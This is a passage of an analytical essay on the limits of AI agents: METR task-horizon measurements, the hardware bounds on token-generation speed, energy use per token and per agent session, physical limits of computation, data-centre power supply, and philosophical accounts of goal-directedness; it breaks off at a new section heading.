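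Choices in the analysis also matter more near the top of the range. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the rate of growth is much better established than any one model's horizon.

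METR published its newest evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to that account, METR had added much longer tasks, and the length of task that models could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months, but the models still fell short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgement. The working-week figure is secondhand and has no confidence interval, so it should be treated as a rough estimate, but it would be more than twice the 16 hours at which METR's earlier tasks stopped giving reliable measurements.

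### Tasks at work

Horizons look much shorter in data from inside AI companies. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's data are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam concludes that METR's benchmark badly overstates what agents can do in practice.

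Some of this gap comes from how the horizon is measured. METR's times are those of generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist may be up to ten times faster. An 80% horizon is also extremely sensitive to impossible requests. If slightly more than a fifth of requests at every length were impossible, even a perfectly reliable agent could not reach 80% at any length.

OpenAI's data can also be used to test whether the failure rate is constant outside METR's benchmark. At a constant rate, an agent that completes 80% of 16-minute tasks would complete about 8% of three-hour tasks. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 35% of tasks lasting four to eight hours. Because these tasks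 are about twice as long, a constant rate would square the success rate, giving 21%.

Staff choose which tasks to give an agent, and they may pick long ones that suit it, which would make the decline in success on longer tasks look less steep than it is. The tasks also vary widely in difficulty. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

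## How fast hardware lets a model run and act

An agent that makes few mistakes can still act too late. Its model writes one token per forward pass, and each pass needs the previous token as part of its input, so the time a pass takes limits how fast the agent can think.

When a model reads a prompt, all the tokens are available at once, so the chips can fetch a layer's parameters from memory once and apply them to every token together. When the model writes, it produces only one new token per pass, so the chips have to fetch the parameters again for each token.

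### The lower bound on time per token

If the chips can't fetch parameters while they wait for one another, then

time per token ≥ (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) + communication delay

Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. At one byte each, they fill 405 gigabytes. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, with 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. Eight H100s can hold the model and together read 26.8 terabytes per second, so one pass takes at least 405 / 26,800 seconds, or about 15 milliseconds. This is about 66 tokens per second, not counting communication between the chips.

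The arithmetic takes far less time. Each token takes two operations per parameter, or 810 billion in total. The eight chips can do these in 0.05 milliseconds at their peak rate for 8-bit numbers, so they spend more than 99% of the pass waiting for memory. At that peak rate, they could read a prompt of 10,000 tokens in about half a second, but writing 10,000 tokens would take two and a half minutes.

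The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same bound and warns that it leaves out factors such as software overhead. This overhead can be large. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models with 7 to 8 billion parameters serving a single user, as they would in a robot. The H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth because the computer's main processor took too long to launch each small operation. The slower L4 chip reached 81%.

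### Delay between chips

More chips can read the parameters faster because each chip holds only a piece of every weight matrix. But each chip then computes only part of each result, and the chips have to exchange and add up these parts before the next operation can start.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models this trade-off. In the simplest version of his model, which ignores arithmetic,

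time per token = 2Lkh(√N − 1) + W / (N × B)

L is the number of layers, k the number of exchanges per layer (four), and h the time for a message between neighbouring chips (about one microsecond). N is the number of chips, W the size of the parameters in bytes, and B the bandwidth of one chip. Dividing each matrix along both rows and columns means that only about √N chips take part in each exchange. For Llama 3.1 405B, which has 126 layers, the formula gives:

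| H100 chips | Reading (ms) | Delay (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15.1 | 1.8 | 59 |
| 39 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 119 |
| 128 | 0.9 | 10.4 | 88 |

Beyond about 39 chips, adding more makes the model slower. Erdil's full calculation also includes the time it takes to start each exchange between chips, which is at least 6.8 microseconds. It gives this model a maximum speed of 122 tokens per second on 48 chips, even with a drafting technique that speeds up generation. Erdil concludes that delay between chips limits speed more than memory bandwidth does. With short contexts, doubling the bandwidth would cut the time per token by only about 20%.

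In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) use a model called LIMINAL to calculate that 128 chips with current memory could give a single user of Llama 3.1 405B about 750 tokens per second, a much higher figure. They assume three exchanges per layer, each lasting 1.5 microseconds, so all 378 take 0.57 milliseconds. Reading from memory takes another 0.8 milliseconds.

The gap between the two results comes mostly from the assumed delay. In Erdil's full model, one exchange among 128 H100s in 16 servers takes about 29 microseconds, and the 504 exchanges in a pass take about 15 milliseconds, or 26 times as long as in LIMINAL. Erdil took his delays from Nvidia's communication software, while Davies and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, used delays demonstrated on especially fast links. Erdil's estimate therefore describes how fast a model could run on H100 servers with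 standard software, while LIMINAL's describes how fast it might run with better engineering.

LIMINAL also leaves out software overhead. When Davies and colleagues timed one of the model's multiplications on a real H100, it took 736 microseconds instead of the predicted 146. A detailed simulation of a commercial chip gave 283 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B, where LIMINAL predicted 495.

LIMINAL predicts 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second with faster memory and a context of 128,000 tokens. The two studies agree that the gains shrink as bandwidth grows, because the delay makes up more of the remaining time. Davies and colleagues expect that exceeding 10,000 tokens per second will take smaller models, shorter contexts or ways to produce several tokens in parallel.

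The speed of light is not yet the main limit on how fast a model runs. Sending 378 signals across 30 metres, one after another, takes at least 38 microseconds, which is a fifteenth of the delay in LIMINAL.

### The cost of remembering the text

For each new token, attention needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These never change as the text grows, so the program that runs the model computes them once and stores them in what engineers call the KV cache (for "key–value"). Its size is

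2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number × users

The factor of 2 is there because the cache holds both keys and values. Llama 3.1 405B has 128 attention heads, but groups of 16 share keys and values, so it has only eight KV heads, each of dimension 128. At one byte per number, a token takes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 bytes, or about 258 kilobytes, and a context of 128,000 tokens takes 33 gigabytes. If the heads didn't share, that context would take 528 gigabytes, more than the model itself.

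The chips can read the parameters once and apply them to one new token from each of several users in the same pass. But each user has a separate cache, and the chips have to read every cache. The table shows the effect on the eight H100s, counting only the time for reading memory.

| Users | Context of each user (tokens) | Total cache (GB) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
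|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 1 | 66 | 66 |
| 1 | 128,000 | 33 | 61 | 61 |
| 7 | 128,000 | 231 | 42 | 295 |
| 227 | 4,000 | 234 | 42 | 9,500 |

The workloads in the last two rows almost fill the memory. Reading a full H100's memory takes 24 milliseconds whatever it contains, so each user gets about 42 tokens per second in both cases. But with short contexts, the same hardware produces 32 times as many tokens in total. The operator therefore has to trade off context length, speed for each user, and number of users.

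Erdil calculates that if a chip rents for $2 an hour, reading the cache alone costs about $6 per million tokens written by Mistral Large 2 at a context of 100,000 tokens. When more than seven users share a pass, reading their caches takes longer than reading the model's parameters.

A different design can shrink the cache. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed vector for each token and uses about 60 kilobytes per token, compared with 360 for Mistral Large 2, but attention then takes more arithmetic.

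### Ways to speed up generation

**Using part of the network.** A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. In most of DeepSeek-V3's layers, each token uses 8 of 256 feed-forward networks, or "experts", plus one that all tokens share. For a single user, the chips read only 3% of the 256. But different users' tokens need different experts, so if the choices are random, 32 users together need about 64% of them, and 100 users about 96%. With 100 users, reading the experts takes almost as long as reading all 256, although each reading serves many users. Davies and colleagues count all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters in every pass, so their speeds for it don't include the saving for a single user.

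Storing parameters at lower precision, with half as many bits each, halves the time needed to read them but doesn't shorten the delay between chips, so Erdil's simple model predicts a maximum speed only about 26% higher. If developers round the parameters too far, the language model also loses some stored knowledge, as Allen-Zhu and Li found with 4-bit parameters.

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This pass takes barely longer than generating one token, because most of the time goes into reading the large model's parameters from memory. The algorithm accepts each drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the large and small models assign to it. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement for the rejected token from a corrected distribution.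 The resulting text has exactly the same probability distribution as text generated by the large model alone.

If each token has an 80% chance of being accepted, a draft of five yields 3.4 tokens on average by Erdil's formula. If the small model takes a tenth as long per pass as the large one, drafting and checking together take as long as 1.5 passes of the large model, so generation is 2.2 times as fast. At an acceptance rate of 30%, the same draft would yield only 1.4 tokens and make generation slightly slower. Drafting therefore helps most on predictable text, where the large model accepts more of the small model's tokens.

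Memory on the same chip as the arithmetic circuits is much faster than memory off the chip, but it takes up a lot of room. Cerebras (2026) makes a chip from an entire silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory and a total bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second, more than 6,000 times that of an H100. A large model has to be spread over many wafers. Each wafer holds a few layers and passes its result to the next, which avoids much of the coordination needed when a layer is split across chips.

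In an earlier announcement, Cerebras reported 969 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit parameters, or about one per millisecond. Reading the parameters would take only 0.04 milliseconds at the stated bandwidth, so most of the time must go to something else, such as communication or operations that have to run one after another. LIMINAL reports that such chips are almost ten times less cost-effective than ordinary designs when users don't need high speeds.

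### Speeds in 2026

Standard services for the leading models run at roughly the speed of the worked example. In *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*, Edwards (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.6 ran at 68.2 tokens per second, and its more expensive fast mode at about 2.5 times that speed. In August, OpenAI announced in *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol would run at up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware for selected customers. OpenAI describes this as up to 14 times the standard speed, which would put the standard speed at about 54 tokens per second.

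Smaller or more specialised models can be faster. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, measured Gemma 4 31B at 3,431 tokens per second on a new type of chip with a context of 100,000 tokens, according to an NVIDIA blog post. Amazon claims up to 2,200 tokens per second for its programming model Ergo on a system with on-chip memory, and over 400 without it, according to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*.

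Ordinary chips have also become much faster at serving one user. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached 848 tokens per second in a single session on a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips, up from 596 about a month earlier on the same rack. In June, Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) reported more than 1,000 tokens per second for a trillion-parameter model on a standard eight-chip server. That speed leaves at most a millisecond per token on average. Even eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, at 8 terabytes per second each, can read only 64 gigabytes in that time, which is too little to hold a trillion parameters. The server therefore can't have read every parameter for every token, and must have used some of the shortcuts above.

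Most of these figures come from vendors, who tend to quote the best case. The figures still show that the bound of 66 tokens per second applies only to one model on one set of chips, and that engineers can exceed it more than tenfold.

### Acting in real time

At 750 tokens per second, a model takes 13 seconds to produce 10,000 tokens of reasoning. That is too slow for deciding when to brake on a motorway, where a car travels about 400 metres in that time. At 54 tokens per second, the same reasoning takes three minutes, which is still fast for most office work, since people rarely answer an email or fix a bug that quickly.

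Shorter reasoning allows faster reactions. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives a typical target of less than 200 milliseconds before the first token of a voice assistant's reply. At 750 tokens per second, a model could generate at most 150 tokens of reasoning in that time, even if it processed the question instantly. A controller that corrects a robot's balance 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds for each correction, enough for seven tokens at the same speed.

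An agent system doesn't have to use its language model for such corrections. A conventional program or a small network can keep the robot upright while the language model decides every few seconds where it should go. The limit on the language model's speed then matters only for decisions that are urgent and too difficult for the faster controller.

### Waiting for everything else

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a task that consists of thinking. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described the general rule, now called Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of the original time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole task becomes faster by a factor of

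1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The table applies this to an agent whose model generates tokens 14 times as fast.

| Share of time spent generating tokens | Speed-up with tokens 14 times as fast | Speed-up with instant tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8.5 | 20 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Cerebras's own measurements show the effect. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a sample of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast in the new mode, and questions from a difficult exam 6.9 times as fast. If token generation really was 14 times as fast throughout, it accounted for about 88% of the original time on the professional tasks. Even instant tokens would then make those tasks only 8.7 times as fast. (Since "up to 14 times" is a maximum, the true speed-up of generation may have been smaller, and generation may have taken up more of the time.)

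The tasks in that sample have short waits, and faster thinking helps less when waits are long. An agent that spends an hour analysing results and nine hours waiting for an experiment can get at most 11% more done in the same time by thinking faster. Waiting for a manager's approval, a delivery or a laboratory culture that grows overnight limits it in the same way. OpenAI hopes that research teams that now review overnight experiments in the morning will be able to get through several rounds in a working day. That can happen if the model's own work takes up most of the night, but generating tokens faster won't shorten an experiment that itself runs for eight hours.

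The shares of time in Amdahl's law aren't fixed, however. An agent that can think quickly might plan its experiments better and need fewer of them, replace some with simulations, or work on another task while it waits.

### More copies

Running more copies of a model increases the total number of tokens written but doesn't speed up steps that depend on one another. If a task needs a million tokens, each depending on the ones before it, a model that writes 54 tokens per second takes about five hours. A thousand copies would take just as long, although together they could write a billion tokens in that time.

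Copies of a model can work on different parts of most tasks at the same time. Amdahl's law then applies, with s as the number of copies. If 20% of a task has to happen in sequence, a thousand copies can finish it at most five times as fast as one, even if coordinating them takes no time.

Growth in the world's stock of chips therefore doesn't necessarily make agents faster. Epoch AI estimates that the agent-running capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). This capacity is the number of requests the chips could handle at once, each with 262,000 tokens already in the cache. The chips' total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold, and the difference comes partly from better memory and faster links. With more capacity, companies can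 run many more agents or let each one try more approaches, but a serial task gets faster only if the time per token falls.

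## How much energy computation takes, and how far that could fall

Every operation on a chip turns electricity into heat, so running a model faster or in more copies takes more power. One watt is one joule per second, and one watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules.

### The energy of a token

A mixture-of-experts model with 49 billion active parameters (those it uses for a given token) performs about 98 billion operations per token, two for each parameter. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, put the H100 at 700 watts and about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, which comes to 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. A token then takes

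98 × 10⁹ × 7 × 10⁻¹³ ≈ 0.07 joules

and an answer of 500 tokens takes about 34 joules, or 0.01 Wh.

This assumes that the chip always works at its peak speed, but real chips spend much of their time and energy moving data. By Ho and colleagues' figures, reading one bit from memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, so reading a 16-bit parameter takes more than 100 times as much energy as one operation. If the chips read 49 billion parameters to write a single token, the reading alone takes about 4 joules. If 100 users share each reading, it takes 0.04 joules per token. (In a mixture of experts, they share less of it.)

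Chips also draw power while they wait. The eight H100s in the earlier example generate 66 tokens per second for one user and a total of 9,500 for 227 users with short contexts. At their full power of 5,600 watts, they would use 85 joules per token with one user and 0.6 with 227. The real difference is smaller, because waiting chips draw less than full power.

Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found that processing more requests at once can cut the energy per token by a factor of three to five. With up to 512 conversations sharing one B200 chip, the model Qwen 3 32B used 0.15 joules per token. Multiplying the number of operations per token by the H100's energy per operation gives 0.045 joules.

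The number of active parameters is also a poor guide to energy use. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, performs less than a tenth of the operations of the 32-billion-parameter model, but used only 3.6 times less energy per token. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) reports roughly 3 joules per written token for a Qwen model with 22 billion active parameters, about 100 times what the operation count suggests. This figure includes the energy for reading the prompt, but not for the host computers or cooling.

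### Energy per answer

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of Google's Gemini chatbot in normal operation. In May 2025, the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh: 0.14 Wh for the AI chips, 0.06 Wh for the processors and memory of their host computers, 0.02 Wh for idle machines kept in reserve, and 0.02 Wh for cooling and power conversion. Counting only the active chips in the most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 Wh. Neither total includes training, outside networks or the user's device.

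The chips' share is about 500 joules, or about 15 times the 34 joules calculated above. The comparison is rough because Google doesn't give the size of the model or the length of the answers.

Google also calculates its "median" in an unusual way. It ranks its models by average energy per prompt and reports the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. A few very long prompts can therefore use a large share of the total energy without affecting the figure, so multiplying 0.24 Wh by the number of prompts may underestimate the total. The figure fell 33-fold in a year. Google attributes most of this to better models, but the figure would also fall if the middle prompt went to a smaller model, so the drop doesn't show that any one model became 33 times as efficient.

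Other estimates for ordinary chat are similar. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average query but did not explain what the figure included. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) calculates 0.31 Wh for large models on H100s, with a middle range of 0.16 to 0.60. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky) gives 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 published estimates and finds that five for standard chatbots lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, once adjusted to count the same parts of the system.

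### Reasoning and agents

Long chains of thought greatly increase the energy used per response. In Chung and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 32B used 95 joules per chat response and 2,192 joules per reasoning response, or 23 times as much. The reasoning responses had 11 times as many tokens, and each token took about twice the energy because the longer responses' caches filled the chip's memory, limiting it to 128 requests at once instead of 512.

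In Yang and Armour's tests, the last tokens of very long outputs took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first. Turning on reasoning in the same model multiplied the energy used on a set of benchmarks by 3.7 on average. The median score rose by 4.5 points, but eight of the 44 pairs they compared scored lower with reasoning, partly because answers hit the output limit.

Longer outputs don't always raise the energy per token. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports about 30 joules per token for a whole system, differing by less than 0.4% between reasoning and direct answers. A problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, took 87 Wh with reasoning and 50 Wh without, because the model wrote 75% more tokens. The steady energy per token would make sense if memory was not limiting how many requests the system could handle at once.

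An agent uses still more, because its model processes the accumulated context again at every step. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimated that his median Claude Code session used 41 Wh over 24 requests and about 592,000 tokens. He used 1,300 Wh on a typical working day.

Zeke Hausfather, a heavier user, analysed eight weeks of his own logs in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. Only 0.4% of the tokens were output, and 96% were earlier context that the model reread from its cache. He estimates that each prompt used 150 Wh (range 60 to 290 Wh). The token counts are exact, but he had to assume the energy per token because Anthropic doesn't publish it. Much of the range comes from uncertainty about the energy used to reread cached text, which he puts at 1% to 25% of the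 energy used to read new text.

| Source | Request | Energy (Wh) | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Chat response, average of open models | 0.05 | AI chips |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Chips, host computers, idle machines, cooling |
| Chung and colleagues | Reasoning response, average of open models | 1.3 | AI chips |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Query 15 times the usual length | 3.9 | Calculated for servers and overhead |
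| Bahi | Reasoning answer, median of estimates | 4.7 | Servers and cooling, but not idle machines |
| The Climate Brink | Prompt to a coding agent | 150 | Logged tokens, assumed energy per token |

### The minimum energy to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must produce a minimum amount of heat, whatever the machine is made of. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a zero or a one, and the machine resets it to zero. Before the reset the cell has two possible states, and afterwards it has one. Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The cell's entropy therefore falls by k ln 2. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this takes an amount of heat of at least

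E = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, or about 27 °C, that is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

An H100 uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. This ratio exaggerates the room for improvement, because a multiplication produces and discards many intermediate bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a simple 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800 transistors, of which about a tenth typically switch at a time. If each switch erases one bit, the minimum for the multiplication is 480 × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, and the H100 uses about 500,000 times as much.

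The H100 has far more circuitry than a bare multiplier. It has about 148,000 transistors for each operation it performs in a clock cycle. If a tenth of them switch, the chip uses only about 16,000 times Landauer's limit for that many switches. How far the chip is from the limit therefore depends on how much of its circuitry an operation needs.

Conventional chips can't reach the limit because they also have to be reliable. A bit keeps its value only if an energy barrier separates its two states, and the chance that heat carries it over a barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT) per attempt. For a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half. Ho and colleagues think that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times the minimum energy.

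### How far conventional chips can improve

Charging and discharging the wires between transistors also costs energy. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate the lowest achievable energy per operation as

E = Q × S + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy used by the transistors, where Q is the heat per switch and S the number of switches. The second is the energy used by the wires, where C is the capacitance per metre (how much charge a metre of wire takes up per volt), L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires and V the voltage. The estimates for each quantity span a wide range. For a 4-bit operation, for example, they run from 30 to 3,000 switches and from 0.1 to 0.6 volts. When every quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the two terms are almost equal, at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules each.

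Drawing random values from these ranges many times gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. A 16-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much circuitry as a 4-bit one, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times as many as the H100 performs. The range within one standard deviation is about 40 to 1,000 times. With a 207-fold improvement, the calculated energy for a token would fall from 0.07 to about 0.0003 joules.

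Hausfather cites an Epoch AI trend in which the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles about every two years. At that rate, chips would be 207 times as efficient as the 2022 H100 by about 2037. Ho and colleagues cite a slower doubling time of 2.7 years for 32-bit arithmetic, which would delay that gain until the early 2040s.

The energy per answer could fall further than the energy per operation. A smaller model might do the same work with fewer operations, or a model might use 4-bit arithmetic, though it would then store less knowledge.

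### Computing without erasing

Landauer's principle applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate destroys information because an output of zero can come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. One such gate takes two bits, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with one if the two bits differ and zero if they match. Applying the gate again restores b.

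A machine can carry out any computation with reversible gates on three bits. It computes the answer, copies it to blank memory, and then runs backwards to return its intermediate results to their starting values without erasing them. The heat per step can then, in principle, be arbitrarily small, but the machine needs more memory and more steps, and its circuits have to charge and discharge gradually because abrupt switching wastes the stored energy.

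Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate because chips would need a substantial redesign to use them. Their 207-fold figure is therefore a limit only for conventional chips.

### The ultimate limits on speed

Physics also limits how fast a given amount of matter can compute. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, gives the bound as

operations per second ≤ 2E / πħ

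where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies this to a one-kilogram computer that uses all the energy in its mass, mc². The result is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second on about 10³¹ bits, at a temperature of around a billion degrees. An older bound by Hans Bremermann, also based on mass and energy, is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for each kilogram.

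An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Even if each operation consists of 10,000 elementary steps, the chip is more than 30 orders of magnitude below these bounds. The bounds don't limit present systems, because no chip can turn its whole mass into energy for computing. Heat, wiring and electricity supply limit chips to far lower speeds.

Brute-force search can reach physical limits much sooner. At one H100 operation per state, going through every state of a program with 100 yes-or-no variables would take about 250 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours). At Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit per state, it would take about one megawatt-hour, roughly what an American household uses in five weeks. With 200 variables, even that minimum would add up to the Sun's entire output for almost 400,000 years, so a better search method would help far more than a better chip.

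### Comparison with the brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 160 Wh in an eight-hour day. The Climate Brink gives a similar figure, 150 Wh, for one prompt to a coding agent. If the prompt replaces a full day of a programmer's work, the agent uses about as much energy as the programmer's brain would in that time, but about 45 times as much if it replaces only ten minutes of work.

The brain does everything people do intellectually on 20 watts, so no law of physics requires a power station for that work. This doesn't show that silicon chips running a language model could do the same, because the brain has a different structure and works slowly, with a huge number of cells active in parallel.

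Comparing the brain's 20 watts with a data centre's gigawatt is misleading, because the data centre serves many people at once. A gigawatt is enough for about 800,000 chat answers per second at 0.34 Wh each. Comparing joules per operation isn't much better, since nobody agrees on what counts as one operation in the brain. Comparing the energy used to finish the same task avoids both problems, but requires deciding whether to include the rest of the person's body, which uses several times as much energy as the brain, and the energy used to train both the person and the model.

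### Supply

The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, and projects 945 TWh by 2030. According to Bahi, the consultancy Gartner expects them to use 565 TWh in 2026, with AI servers using 31% of it. That share is about 175 TWh, or an average of 20 gigawatts. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* quotes a much higher estimate of 1,050 TWh for all data centres in 2026. To reach that, consumption would have had to grow by almost 60% a year from 2024, but it has grown by 12% a year since 2017.

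Single data centres have also become very large. According to Ostrovsky, the first phase of a new Meta site should reach 1.7 gigawatts by early 2028, about as much as Seattle uses at its peak. If trends continue, training a leading model could take 10 gigawatts by 2030, more than the largest American power plant's 7 gigawatts. Companies could then spread the training over several connected sites.

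The price of electricity is not the main obstacle. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run an H100 for five years, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, costs about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. At the same rate, Couch's 1,300 Wh a day cost about 13 cents, while Anthropic charges $15 to $20 for the day's tokens.

Getting the electricity to the chips is harder. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies have had to wait for grid connections and have turned to gas turbines on their own sites. xAI used turbines to get a 140-megawatt data centre running in 122 days, though this worsened air pollution nearby. Ostrovsky expects supply to grow with demand, because companies that can pay for the chips can also pay for the power. A lack of power can therefore delay a data centre, even though electricity is a small part of its cost. If supply does grow with demand, how much companies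 build in total depends more on whether they can get and pay for the chips.

### Copies and long runs

If a model uses 3 joules per token, as Yang and Armour measured, and host computers, idle machines and cooling raise this to about 5, then one copy running at 54 tokens per second draws about 275 watts. At that rate, 20 gigawatts could run roughly 70 million copies at once if none of it went to training. Agents that keep rereading a long context use more energy, about 48 joules per token written by Hausfather's figures. That is 2.6 kilowatts at the same speed, so 20 gigawatts could run fewer than 8 million of these agents. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, the agents would need about as much power as all the world's data centres in 2026.

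Energy hardly limits a single agent. At 48 joules per token, writing a billion tokens uses about 13 megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs $1,300. At 54 tokens per second, it takes seven months. Time is therefore usually a tighter limit than energy for one long run whose steps depend on one another.

A power shortage limits how many copies of a model can run at once and how long their operators can afford to run them. It doesn't change which function the model computes or what it could do in a longer run. More efficient chips or more power stations raise those limits without any change to the model.

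## What it means to pursue an end

The limits described so far concern what a language model can compute and store, and the resources it can use. Whether these limits stop it from pursuing an end depends on what pursuing an end involves, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about that.

Four cases help to compare definitions of pursuing an end. A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is colder than 20 °C and off when it is warmer. A chess program searches millions of continuations and plays the move that leads to the position with the highest score. A bacterium swims towards sugar. A person who has to catch a train at 8:15 sets an alarm, packs the night before, and calls a taxi when the bus doesn't come.

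People often confuse three claims about such systems. The first is that a system behaves as if it were directed at an end. The second is that it contains a representation of the end, meaning an internal state that stands for the result and helps bring it about. The third is that the end is the system's own, and not just one that somebody gave it. All three claims are true of the person. The chess program contains a representation of checkmate, but its programmers chose that end. The bacterium arguably has an end of its own, staying alive, but it probably contains no representation of that end.

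### Predicting a system from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it predicts its behaviour well. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. An opponent can often guess a chess program's next move by assuming that the program wants to win and knows where the pieces are, whereas nobody can work out the move from the currents in the program's chips. The same kind of assumption predicts that the person will take a taxi. Assuming that the thermostat wants the room at 20 °C also predicts its behaviour correctly, but no better than a description of its switch does. Assuming that a bacterium wants food predicts roughly where it will go, though the prediction fails for chemicals that attract bacteria without feeding them.

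Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call this kind of view interpretationism. They stress that it attributes beliefs and desires together. For example, someone who walks to a closed station may still want to catch the train, if they believe the station is open.

Their best evidence in favour of language models comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and debug code across many files, run tests, and try another approach when a plan fails. It is natural to describe these agents as wanting to meet the user's specification and having beliefs about the code.

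Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious evidence against language models having goals. A small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and then no single goal predicts it. They consider two replies. Perhaps each session is a separate agent with its own goals, so that a session playing chess has the goal of winning but no goal concerning the poem that another session is writing. Or perhaps one goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different outputs. The second reply seems weaker to me, because almost any answer can count as an attempt to please, so the supposed goal predicts very little. A better test would be to infer a goal from some sessions and see whether it predicts the model's behaviour when the prompt is reworded. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

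### A score for goal-directedness

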